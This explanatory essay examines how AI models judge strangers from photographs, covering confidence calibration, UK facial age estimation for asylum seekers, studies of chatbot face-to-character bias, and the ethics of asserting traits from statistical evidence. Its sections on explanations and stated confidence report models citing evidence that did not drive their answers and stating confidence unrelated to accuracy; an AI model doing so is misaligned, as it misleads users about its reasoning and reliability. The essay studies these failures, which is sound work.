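When a model answers questions about images, its stated confidence can be much less informative than the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on degraded pictures. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a pairwise accuracy of up to 99%, while the same model's stated confidence did no better than chance. Michael and colleagues found almost no such gap for three models answering text questions, where stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the probabilities. Neither method is reliably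 better, and a result for one model or kind of question may not hold for another.

Training can improve a model's confidence figures without connecting them to what the model sees. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a method that makes a model state its confidence in two parts, one for what it sees in the picture and one for what it infers from that. This division suits appearance judgments, because a model might be 95% sure that a man is smiling and only 55% sure that he is extraverted given the smile. But the method combines the two with a harmonic mean, which gives 70% here. That is too high if the answer depends on both steps being right, because the answer then can't be more likely than the weaker step, at 55%.

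*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a model trained by this method, varying parts of its written analysis and measuring how far its confidence shifted. The model's confidence in what it saw hardly moved in 64–73% of cases before the training and in 70–79% after it. A model like this may have learned how often it is right on a certain kind of question without learning to tell a clear picture from an unclear one, which would make it more like the model that gives 55% for everyone.

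### What can be measured without a criterion

In all these tests, the researchers knew the answers or the true odds. Calculating reliability or resolution requires knowing what share of the claims in each pile is true. Nobody can know that for "is he honest?", because there is no agreed criterion for honesty. If a model rates each of a thousand strangers 70% likely to be honest, we can check whether it gives the same figures tomorrow and whether it rates them 30% likely to be dishonest when we reverse the question, but it could pass both checks and still be wrong about everybody.

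A known base rate allows another check on calibration. Suppose a reliable survey finds that 5% of the men in a city are gay, and a model's probabilities for a random sample of those men average 20%. The model's probabilities must be too high on average, even if no one knows which men in the sample are gay. But a model that assigns 5% to every man would pass this check, so passing doesn't show that a model has learned anything from the photographs.

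Calibration is easier to assess when a criterion exists, even if the person making the judgment can't check it. The passenger on the train never finds out whether the man opposite is ill, but researchers could photograph a thousand people, have doctors examine them, and measure a model's calibration against the doctors' findings. The passenger could then rely on that measurement if the man resembled the people in the study. Where researchers can't get the criterion either, they have to use a proxy label, a checkable stand-in for the truth.

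### Raters and questionnaires as stand-ins

The easiest substitute for a correct answer is other people's opinion. Researchers could show each photograph to a hundred raters and train a model to output 80% when 80 of them think the person looks honest. The model would then be good at predicting whether raters think someone looks honest. Treating its output as the probability that the person is honest would assume that, among people whom 80% of raters consider honest-looking, 80% are honest.

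The trust games in Zurich show why that assumption fails. A model calibrated to the students' opinions would give different probabilities to the two altered versions of a trustee's photograph, although the man and the amount he returned were the same. Calibrating to raters means calibrating to their consensus, so the model would state their shared prejudices with as much confidence as their agreement suggests.

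Ratings can also affect a model's confidence unintentionally. Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, this training may teach models to sound surer. When nobody can check an answer, raters have little basis for judging it except how convincing it sounds.

Self-reports are a better proxy for some traits. Using them assumes that people know the truth about themselves and are willing to tell it, which is plausible for sexual orientation in an anonymous survey and less plausible for honesty. If 90% of people, including most of the liars, describe themselves as honest, a model that gives everyone a 90% probability of being honest will be perfectly calibrated to the questionnaire, regardless of how many people are actually honest.

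Even with a good questionnaire, the model's claim should specify what was measured, such as "55% likely to score above the middle on an extraversion questionnaire", and be no more confident than the correlation supports. Kachur and colleagues' personality model reached an average correlation of 0.24. At that level, calibrated predictions would be about a quarter as spread out as real scores, and most would be close to the average.

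### Calibration carried over from other questions

Perhaps a model could learn to state its confidence accurately on questions whose answers can be checked, and then do the same on questions whose answers can't. This assumes that the signs of a wrong answer are the same in both cases. For example, if low probabilities and frequent changes of answer accompany mistakes in mathematics, they would also have to accompany mistakes about strangers.

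Tests of whether calibration carries over from one set of checkable questions to another have had mixed results. *Confidence Before Answering* found that add-on tools for estimating a model's confidence could improve calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but the improvement did not consistently hold for programming and factual questions.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested transfer across a much smaller gap, between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSMHard, a harder version of it. Corrections learned on the easier set improved calibration on the harder one for both models in the study, but transfer in the other direction generally made calibration worse. A plausible reason is that a model learns from hard problems to lower its confidence, and then keeps it too low on easy ones.

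*BaseCal* (2026) offers a more encouraging result. The method trains on questions without their answers, using signals from the base model, the version of a language model that exists before the company turns it into a chatbot. Its calibration held up on question sets it hadn't trained on, such as trivia and exam questions. But the researchers could only establish this because those sets had answer keys, so testing methods like this still requires answers.

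The tests therefore cover transfer from one set of exam-style questions to another, and judging a stranger's character differs from either mathematics set much more than the two sets differ from each other. Disagreement between a model's answers may also be a less reliable warning of error. A model that gets a hard sum wrong will often give different wrong answers on different attempts, but it may give the same wrong answer every time when a question has a stereotyped answer.

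A fairer test would use traits that can be checked. Researchers could train a model's confidence on visible facts and ages, then test its calibration when it judges extraversion from photographs of people with neutral expressions, checking its judgments against their questionnaire scores. Poor calibration on this test would be strong evidence against assuming that calibration carries over to judgments of honesty, while good calibration would be weaker evidence in favour, because judgments of honesty still couldn't be checked.

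### Age estimation: a known error rate and an unknown age

Facial age estimation falls between the checkable and uncheckable cases. Developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages are known, so they can measure its error across a population. But an officer who uses it on a boy without papers can't find out whether it is wrong about him.

NIST has tested dozens of age-estimation algorithms on about 11 million photographs from US visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best average error on the visa photographs from NIST's 2014 test has since fallen to 3.1 years. In results updated to August 2025, errors for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years, depending on the algorithm and the set of photographs. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age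 estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that the newest algorithms had smaller errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups.

Near the age of 18, however, even a small error matters. The Home Office puts the average error of the best systems at about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. If estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that means a standard deviation of about 3.1 years, and roughly 32% of people aged sixteen and a half would get an estimate of 18 or over.

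The results for Cognitec, the German company whose software the Home Office has chosen, are worse than that. In June 2026, Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, analysed NIST's data on the company's latest algorithm. The software put more than a third of 16-year-olds at 18 or over when it used good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two-thirds when it used webcam pictures taken at the border. Scatter alone can't explain the second figure, because if most 16-year-olds get an estimate of at least 18, the typical estimate is too high by a year or more.

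Shops and websites allow for such errors with a "challenge age". They might ask for proof of age from anyone the software estimates to be under 25, although the legal limit is 18. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results, an earlier Cognitec algorithm estimated only 2.7% of 17-year-olds in the office photographs to be 25 or over. With a challenge age of 25, many adults have to show a document, which is a small nuisance in a shop. At the border, the people concerned have no document to show, so a higher challenge age would mean treating more adults as children.

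### The Home Office's plan

The software is not yet in use for asylum decisions. The Home Office is testing it during 2026 and was still planning to start using it in 2027 when Jha wrote about it in November 2026. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reported a three-year contract worth £322,000 from June 2026 and described it as a move into operational use, which is premature by the Home Office's account. The department says officers will still make every decision and the estimate will be additional information. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the trials.

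In June, 63 organisations asked the Home Office to halt the plan, in a letter published as Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office Should Halt AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* (2026). In October, Foxglove's campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood* complained that the government was still refusing to publish its impact assessments.

A fair comparison would be between the software and the officers, who make many mistakes without it, but the officers' error rate is also unclear. According to POST, later decisions found that 17% of the people whom officers first judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were children. The share was much higher in the inspection sample (22 out of 29), which came from an earlier period and covered only cases that a local authority later decided. The 17% figure appears to count people as adults if nobody reassessed their age.

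This makes it hard to know later whether the software helped. In its guide, the Home Office promises "greater confidence to staff at the front line". If more confident officers leave fewer cases in doubt, and fewer people then get a second assessment, recorded mistakes could fall even if officers made just as many. A child treated as an adult may go into adult accommodation or detention. Jha notes that the first decision cannot be appealed, only challenged through judicial review.

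The officer's added confidence may also be unjustified, because the software is judging the same face. Stress and a hard journey can make a boy look older to both. They could then agree on an age that is too high, and the officer would be wrong to treat the software's estimate as independent support.

The people in the tests differ from the people at the border as well. A Home Office report from April 2025, leaked to Lighthouse Reports, covered 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people in the data had photographs from their first encounter with officials, and those pictures were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The Home Office could not tell whether picture quality or people's health was the main cause of the errors. Officers who rely on the published error rates for undocumented arrivals have to assume that calibration carries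 over from the tested group, much as users have to assume that a chatbot calibrated on trivia questions is also calibrated when it judges character.

### Errors that an average hides

Software can be well calibrated across a whole population but badly calibrated for groups within it. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 people an 80% chance of being an adult, and 800 of them are adults. Half of the people come from one region, and 450 of those 500 are adults. The other 500 come from a second region, and only 350 of them are adults. The 80% figure is correct overall, but an officer who relies on it would expect 100 children among the people from the second region, when there are 150.

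Age-estimation software makes more errors for some groups than for others. Cognitec's software estimated that more than half of 16-year-old West Africans were over 18, compared with fewer than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. The leaked report, on an unnamed supplier, gave an average error of 4.6 years for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. Lighthouse Reports points out that sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group in UK age assessments in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%. Cognitec replied that all the algorithms in NIST's test have such biases and that its own biases are low compared with those of similarly accurate software.

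Raising the challenge age reduces the number of children misjudged in every group, but not evenly. At a challenge age of 18, West African 16-year-olds are more than twice as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be taken for adults, and at 24 they are more than ten times as likely.

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter standard designed for this problem. It requires a model's probabilities to match the actual frequencies within every group on a long list. The list can include overlapping groups, such as girls, West Africans, West African girls, and people in webcam photographs. A program searches for a group in which a stated probability doesn't match the actual frequency, corrects it, and searches again. In the example above, it would change "80%" to 70% for people from the second region.

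The search has to end. Each correction lowers the Brier score by at least the squared gap times the share of people affected. If the program corrects only gaps of at least five percentage points that affect at least 1% of people, every correction lowers the score by at least 0.05² × 0.01, or 0.000025. The score is always between 0 and 1, so the program can make at most 40,000 corrections.

Multicalibration doesn't make a model equally informative about everyone. If poor photographs make one group's ages harder to estimate, the model should give less extreme probabilities for that group, so the officer can at least see not to rely on them. Multicalibration also protects only the groups on the list, so it can't solve the reference-class problem for a particular boy.

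Most importantly, calibration needs the true answer for enough people in every group. The 500 people photographed at first encounter would make about 42 per group if they were spread evenly over six regions and two sexes, and fewer if they were also divided by age. If the system were judging honesty, the true answer would not be known for anyone. An officer can use a correction for West African boys only if he knows that the boy is West African, which may be as hard to establish as the boy's age if the boy has no papers.

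## What current AI models say about people in photographs

Developers train face classifiers and age-estimation software for one task each. Chatbots learned their associations with faces from general training on text and pictures, but they will often judge a stranger from a photograph when a user asks. Most tests compare these judgments with other people's impressions, because the true facts about the person in the photograph aren't available.

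### Agreement with human impressions

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, ran 13 experiments on four models, with nearly 8,000 trials in total. In the first, they showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated images, each pair showing two versions of one face, and asked which person was more competent, or which was more incompetent. Earlier researchers had used people's ratings of many faces to work out which features made a face look competent, then added or removed those features with software. The two versions in each pair were 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart in how competent they were designed to look.

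In 88% of 600 trials, GPT-4o chose the face that people would be more likely to call competent. This rose to 98% in the trials where the faces differed most in how competent they looked. When the faces differed in how trustworthy they looked, it made the expected choice 73% of the time. It did so 97% of the time when the difference was largest and 53% of the time, no better than chance, when it was smallest.

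These faces and their ratings could have been in GPT-4o's training data, although the model failed to identify the faces when asked. Lehr and colleagues therefore also used photographs of rhesus macaques that people had rated as nice or mean. GPT-4o picked the monkey rated as nice as the more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials, so it had apparently learned something general about which features people trust.

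The paper's experiments measure how closely the models agree with people. The paper describes the models' inferences as incorrect, but the human faces are not those of real people, so there was no actual competence to misjudge. The people the models are compared with are barely more accurate than guessing, so a model that reproduces their impressions has no obvious way to do better.

Lehr and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o exaggerates the human bias. They estimated from people's ratings of the same faces that people would make the expected choice about 63% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. In a separate test with ratings from 1 to 9, a face's position on the competence scale explained 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and under 4% in people's.

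Much of that gap may arise because the paper compares repeated ratings from one model with ratings from many people, which vary more. A fairer comparison would use the average of many people's ratings, or repeated ratings from the same person. The paper does not establish how much of the gap comes from stronger bias rather than more consistent ratings.

Other research has found that AI models also resemble people in how their ratings of different traits are related. People's ratings of faces on many traits mostly reduce to two dimensions, valence (roughly, how pleasant and trustworthy someone looks) and dominance (how powerful or assertive they look). *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (2025) found nearly the same structure in generative models' ratings. Many of the models also showed a third dimension, as did people in many parts of the world.

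### How models learn these impressions

Studies of CLIP, an older kind of vision-language model, suggest how this happens. CLIP turns pictures and their captions into lists of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers so that each picture ends up close to its own caption and far from other captions. Researchers can then measure how close a face is to a phrase such as "a trustworthy person".

Suppose people on the web write "friendly" more often under pictures of round, smiling faces than under pictures of angular ones. A model trained on these captions will place round faces nearer to the word "friendly", although nobody has told it that round-faced people are friendly. It can't distinguish captions by people who knew the person from captions by people who were only reacting to the picture.

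*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared CLIP models with human raters. The models' judgments were closest to people's on qualities that are easy to see and that a society broadly agrees on, such as age and happiness. Models trained on the largest dataset, LAION-2B, had more human-like biases on most attributes than the other models. Training on more data of this kind therefore seems to make a model reproduce people's impressions more closely, including the mistaken ones.

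These models' judgments depend on the photograph as well as the person in it. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024) changed one feature of a face at a time and found that expression affected CLIP's social judgments more than age did, and that lighting affected them as much as age. It also found that CLIP's judgments of Black women's faces were extreme across different ages and expressions.

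Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o is more likely to have learned its bias from written descriptions of people than from labelled faces. The CLIP results make captioned pictures a plausible source too, and a chatbot could have learned the bias from both.

### From impressions to decisions

A model could describe how someone looks and still give advice that doesn't depend on looks. To test this, Lehr and colleagues asked models which of two people to hire as president of a large university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage their retirement savings. The table gives the share of trials in which each model chose the more competent-looking face.

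| Model | Who is more competent? All pairs | Who is more competent? Closest pairs | Hiring and money decisions, all pairs | Hiring and money decisions, closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 70% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 79% | 89% | 69% |

GPT-4o also had to say, from two faces, which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time, and 91% of the time when the faces differed most in how trustworthy they looked.

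These percentages measure how consistently a model chooses the same face, and they are easy to misread as confidence. If a model has to pick one of two people and knows nothing about them beyond their faces, a tiny preference is enough to settle every trial the same way. Choosing the same man in 91 trials out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the model considers him 91% likely to be a serial killer, or even much likelier to be one than the other man. The man doesn't exist, but measuring confidence by asking repeatedly and counting agreement would still make the model appear almost certain about him.

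Lehr and colleagues also encouraged the models to answer by telling them to rely on their instincts when unsure, which few users would do. The researchers had tested a larger pool of crime questions and kept only ones that GPT-4o would answer, so the results can't show how often it refuses. They didn't select the hiring questions this way, but a real employer would usually have a CV as well as a face, and these experiments don't show how much the face would matter then.

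Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, showed models one photograph of a real person at a time, which is closer to what a user does. They used portraits of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothing, plus a copy of each altered with a selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the people more attractive after filtering and none less attractive. Seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters answered 91 questions about each picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure.

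Attractiveness affected the answers in 86% of the 91 scenarios on average. In 95% of the scenarios where researchers would expect a "halo effect", the models were more likely to attribute the good quality to the attractive version. A filter adds no information about whether someone is intelligent or confident, so any answer that changes because of it must be wrong for one of the two pictures. But the percentages show how often a difference was statistically detectable, not how large it was. With hundreds of pairs of pictures and several versions of every question, even a small shift would be detectable.

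The best evidence on the size of such shifts comes from *StylisticBias* by Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026). They generated 500 faces and changed one thing at a time, such as the hair, glasses, make-up or clothes. Six open models then answered 25 questions about each picture by choosing between two words, such as "wealthy" and "poor". The researchers varied the order of the words and repeated every question, collecting about 28 million answers in total.

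On average, the changes raised the chance that a model would choose "stylish" over "unstylish" by 24 percentage points, and "wealthy" over "poor" by 11. For "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy", the average shift was close to zero. About 15 visual details accounted for nearly 80% of the total effect, and clothing had the largest effect. Worn or distressed clothing typically shifted the answers by 17 points and business clothing by 12, but the pictures with changed clothing also showed the whole body, so the framing may explain some of that effect.

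Some of these shifts could be reasonable, since a worn coat is weak evidence that its owner has little money. A beauty filter, however, isn't evidence of anything. The people in Kolli and colleagues' pictures were artificial, so the study can't show whether the models gave the coat too much weight. It does show that the effect of an outfit depended on who wore it. Smart casual clothes improved the models' judgments of old people by 17 points and of young people by 8.

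Differences in method may explain why the result for trustworthiness was near zero in one study and 97% for GPT-4o in another. One study altered the shape of the face, while the other mostly altered clothes and grooming. GPT-4o also received two faces side by side, which draws attention to small differences, while the six open models received one picture at a time. A user with a single photograph of the man in the dark jumper might therefore get a less predictable verdict on his honesty than the 97% suggests.

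Models may also discriminate indirectly through such impressions. Lehr and colleagues note that the competent-looking faces in their experiments also looked more masculine to people. A model trained not to prefer men for a job could still favour them if it preferred competent-looking faces.

### Answers checked against the truth

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 508 everyday videos that 58 Chinese volunteers had already posted online. The models had to infer the gender, age group, education, marital status, monthly income, place of residence and occupation of the person who made each video, and the correct answers were known. Sixty other people each did the same for ten videos.

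The paper describes the models' ability as "super-human", but models could answer "unknown", and their accuracy covers only the videos for which they gave an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right about marital status in 88% of its answers, compared with 48% for people, but it answered for only about one video in ten. People gave an answer every time, except when guessing where somebody lived. A model that answers only when the video shows a clear sign, such as a wedding ring, will seem much more accurate than people who have to guess about everybody.

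The table compares Qwen-VL-Plus with the human participants. This comparison is fairer because the model gave an answer on education, income and occupation for more than 90% of the videos.

| Fact about the video's maker | Qwen-VL-Plus | People |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 41% | 38% |
| Income | 26% | 23% |
| Occupation | 35% | 30% |
| Age group | 39% | 56% |

The model was only slightly better on the first three and much worse at judging age. Even so, 35% is well above chance for occupation, since there were 22 options and a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time. For marital status, participants were right 48% of the time. They would have done better by ignoring the videos and always answering "single", since about 52% of the video makers were single.

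These inferences also relied on much more than how a person looked. The videos contained street signs, furniture and books, and sometimes the maker never appeared. To find out what mattered, Zhang and colleagues hid one kind of object at a time and ran the models again. Hiding the people lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points for occupation, 6 for age and 5 for gender, but had no detectable effect on accuracy for education, marital status, income or location.

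Models have some ability to work out facts about strangers, which matters for privacy, but much of that ability consists of reading the surroundings. None of the seven facts was a character trait, and the results give no reason to think that the same models could judge from a plain portrait whether someone is honest.

### The reasons models give

A model asked to justify a judgment will usually produce a plausible explanation. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 27 models had detected the evidence that would support their personality ratings. The study used 1,104 fifteen-second videos of people talking. The models rated each person on the Big Five traits, using a five-level scale from very low to very high, and explained the ratings. They also answered multiple-choice questions about details of the video, such as when the speaker's expression changed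 or what a gesture suggested.

The benchmark's correct answers are crowdsourced ratings from people who watched the clips, so its target is apparent personality, the impression a person makes.

On this easier target, most models matched the crowd's level between 42% and 57% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, matched it 64% of the time. Because 47.5% of the crowd's ratings were "medium", a model could have scored 47.5% by giving that answer every time, and eight of the 27 models scored lower. The paper compares the models with random guessing, which would be right only 20% of the time, and this makes their results look better than they are.

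Kang and colleagues counted a video as correctly rated if the model got at least three of the five traits right. For an average of 51% of correctly rated videos, the same model failed more than half of the questions about the video's details. They call this percentage the "prejudice rate". It was 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% for GPT-5.5, 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for GPT-4o.

"Prejudice" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. Many of the questions asked for an exact time or a small region of the picture, and the models were worst at locating things. A model might detect that a man leaned forward and smiled, rate him as agreeable for that reason, and still fail to identify the time as 12.6 seconds. According to the paper, the design of the questions may account for part of the rate.

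Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. In one example, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated a young man as low in extraversion, as the crowd had, and gave very similar explanations. They were then asked which trait his behaviour supported over a four-second stretch in which he looked down and to the left while talking. Gemini chose low extraversion, the official answer, while GPT-4o chose conscientiousness because he seemed to be thinking carefully. Outgoing people also look away when they think, so the official answer is an appearance judgment that nobody has checked. In Funder's terms, the questions mostly test whether a model detected a cue, not whether the cue is relevant.

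Zhang and colleagues tested explanations more directly. They asked models how much each object had contributed to an answer, then compared the replies with what happened when they hid the object. The two measures correlated fairly well for gender (0.71) and age (0.60), but the correlation for location was 0.17 and not statistically significant. The models said mobile phones contributed 93% when working out where somebody lived, but hiding the phones made the answers more accurate by almost 9 percentage points. That result could be a fluke, since the researchers tested ten kinds of object on seven questions. The weak overall correlation for location is better evidence that a model can cite an object that didn't help it.

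A detailed explanation shouldn't make a user much more confident in a model's judgment. "He seems introverted because he avoids eye contact" sounds better supported than "he seems introverted", but the model may have reached that judgment in some other way, and avoiding eye contact may not be a sign of introversion.

### How sure the models say they are

Most of these experiments prevented the models from expressing doubt. Gulati et al. and Kolli et al. accepted only "(a)" or "(b)" as an answer, and Lehr et al. made the models choose between two faces. Forced choices make bias easier to measure, but they can't show whether a chatbot would otherwise have said "he looks honest to me" or "he is clearly honest".

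Zhang and colleagues did ask for a confidence figure with each answer. The table compares the average confidence of one model, Qwen-VL-Max, with its accuracy on whole videos.

| Fact about the video's maker | Average stated confidence | Correct when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 62% | 79% |
| Occupation | 61% | 35% |
| Marital status | 46% | 67% |
| Income | 45% | 18% |

The model was about equally confident about gender and occupation, although it was right more than twice as often about gender. It was overconfident on the two hardest questions and underconfident on the two easier ones, the same pattern that Michael and colleagues found with text questions. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are approximate because the confidence averages may include some videos where the model answered "unknown".

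Models' more confident answers were not always more accurate. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged gender from a selection of still frames, the correlation between its confidence and accuracy was 0.63. With whole videos, the correlation was −0.04, but the reported percentages suggest that the model judged only about 50 of them, so part of the drop may be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a correlation of −0.35 for occupation, meaning that its more confident answers were wrong more often.

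People were no better at knowing when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.09 for occupation and 0.03 for gender, neither distinguishable from zero. The best model result was much stronger, so a model's confidence can be a useful sign of whether it is right. But a user would have to know which model, question and kind of input that result applies to. All seven questions also had correct answers, and the study did not measure confidence about honesty, intelligence or sexual orientation.

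### Refusing to say who is gay

Developers train chatbots to decline some questions about people, usually including questions about sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested whether models nonetheless have an idea of what a gay person looks like. They used two image-editing models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini.

The researchers first showed two models 150 AI-generated faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused, typically explaining that nobody can determine this from appearance. When the researchers showed them two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, the models refused 91–92% of the time.

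The researchers then gave each model 1,002 artificial faces and told it to edit every person to look gay or straight, in combination with one of four ethnic labels. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added a rainbow pin or a romantic partner, so the instructions ruled out symbols and extra people. Google's model carried out almost every request. OpenAI's model refused 17% to 30% of them, depending on the set of faces, and refused to make people look gay more often than straight. It sometimes refused a request and then accepted the same one on another attempt.

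Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of edit apart. The classifiers were right 83–84% of the time for Google's model and 87–88% for OpenAI's, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better than chance at separating two random halves of the "gay" pictures, or two halves of the "straight" ones. The models were therefore making consistent changes for each label.

The refusals kept the models from expressing any confidence about a person's sexual orientation, but the stereotype they had learned still appeared when they were asked to draw faces. A model's refusal to judge people therefore doesn't show that it hasn't learned a stereotype about them. Some difference between the pictures was expected, since a model that drew the same face for both labels would not have followed its instructions. The pictures also aren't evidence about how gay people look, because every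 face was artificial.

The same stereotype could affect answers to questions that don't mention orientation. The researchers also asked for character sketches of the people in the edited pictures, and report that the sketches differed systematically depending on the label used for the edit, even though the original face was the same. Someone who read only the sketches could not tell that a stereotype had shaped them.

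### Results for newer models

Newer releases have replaced all the main commercial models in these experiments. GPT-4o, which Lehr and colleagues used in seven of their 13 experiments, is several generations old. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also have successors, as do GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each company's newest model in Kang and colleagues' benchmark. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to the chatbots people use in December 2026.

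Comparisons between older and newer models have produced mixed results. GPT-5's judgments matched human impressions more closely than GPT-4o's, and the difference was largest when the models gave advice on hiring and money. When shown the two most similar versions of a face, GPT-4o chose almost at random, while GPT-5 recommended the more competent-looking person 91% of the time. Better vision may partly explain this, because a model must detect a small difference between faces for that difference to bias its advice.

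Google's open Gemma models changed in the opposite way. In the experiments by Kolli and colleagues, changes in appearance affected Gemma-4's judgments less than Gemma-3's. The effect fell by 42% for judgments of wealth and style, and by up to 58% for judgments of personality. The two models differ in size as well as age, so the improvement may not come from better training against bias.

Newer models also answered more of the questions about what had happened in a video. For OpenAI's models, the rate of correct ratings without the supporting details fell from 70% for GPT-4o to 33% for GPT-5.4 and 16% for GPT-5.5. If that trend has continued, a current chatbot will probably describe a stranger's expression and gestures quite accurately. Its conclusions about the stranger's character could still be as unreliable as GPT-4o's, and it would give more convincing reasons for them.

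## When evidence is good enough to assert something about a person

In Kosinski and Wang's example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, nine of the ten men with the highest scores were gay. Suppose the man in the dark jumper is one of those ten. If a model's output were "he is gay", it would have a 90% chance of being right, but that might not be enough to justify the assertion. "He is gay" puts the claim forward as true, while "he may be gay" and "there is a 90% chance that he is gay" commit the speaker to less.

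Most judgments from appearance are nowhere near 90% likely to be right. If looking trustworthy only raises the chance that someone is trustworthy from 50% to 54%, hardly any rule would allow a flat "he is trustworthy". High probabilities are harder to deal with, and some don't depend on appearance at all. If 95% of men are straight, "he is straight" is 95% likely to be right about a man chosen at random, without a photograph. Three arguments from philosophy count against flat assertions of this kind: the speaker doesn't know that the claim is true, a mistake could seriously wrong the person it describes, and even believing the claim can wrong that person.

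### The argument from knowledge

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Applied to photographs, the argument runs:

1. A speaker should flatly assert something only if they know it.
2. A belief that rests only on a statistical pattern is not knowledge, however probable it is.
3. A judgment about a hidden trait from a photograph rests only on a statistical pattern.
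4. So nobody should flatly assert such a judgment.

Everyday conversation supports Williamson's rule. If someone says "he's gay", it is fair to ask "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* points out that a speaker who then answers "I think so" or "probably" has replaced the original claim with a weaker one.

The usual argument for the premise about statistics uses lottery tickets. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two tickets after the draw. The first had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and its owner hasn't heard the result. The second had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and its owner has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, which could contain a misprint. Given the newspaper's report and the possibility of a misprint,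 the chance that the second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that the second owner knows their ticket lost and the first doesn't, though the probabilities are identical.

Courts make a similar distinction. In the best-known example, a bus causes harm. If an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company, a court can rely on her. If there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area, a court will typically refuse to find against it on that figure alone. In another example, a thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. It seems wrong to convict John, who was there, of gatecrashing just because 99% of the crowd did it. L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) wrote two of the central philosophical discussions of this problem.

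### Sensitivity and the guilty look

Enoch and colleagues explain these reactions with a property they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, so the second owner would not have believed it had lost. The first owner would still have expected to lose. If the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have named that company, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same.

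The claim that the man in the jumper is smiling passes this test, because a model with good vision would not have made it if he weren't. A rough estimate of his age also passes, because a man of seventy rarely looks thirty. The claim that he is honest fails, because he would most likely have the same face if he were dishonest, and a model judging by his face would still call him honest.

Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* draws a related distinction between belief and credence. A credence is a degree of confidence, reflected in how someone would bet. Believing something means ruling out the alternative, so someone who believes something false has made a mistake, while someone who only gave it a 90% chance may not have. Buchak argues that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence.

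In one of her examples, you leave a seminar room and return to find your phone gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You should bet on Jake, at odds of ten to one. But you shouldn't believe that he did it, and if you accused him, he could fairly object that you only know something about men in general. Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal, and a witness who is 90% reliable says she saw Jake take the phone. The probability that he took it is now 90%, slightly lower than the earlier 91%, but you may believe that he did.

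Buchak argues that blame depends on belief. Someone who is 99% sure, and believes, that a person stole a chocolate bar feels a little indignation. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a person robbed a hungry orphan should withhold indignation, rather than feel a fifth of what such a robbery deserves. *Statistical resentment* similarly argues that even if 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other, that figure can't justify resenting a particular one, though a reliable friend's report could.

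Buchak also considers a version in which Jake looks guilty. If guilty looks are a strong sign of guilt, she thinks you may believe that he took the phone, because his guilt would have caused the look. A face can therefore be the better kind of evidence, and the premise that judgments from photographs rest only on statistical patterns is too sweeping. But it is a big assumption that guilty looks are a strong sign of guilt, because people look uneasy for many reasons.

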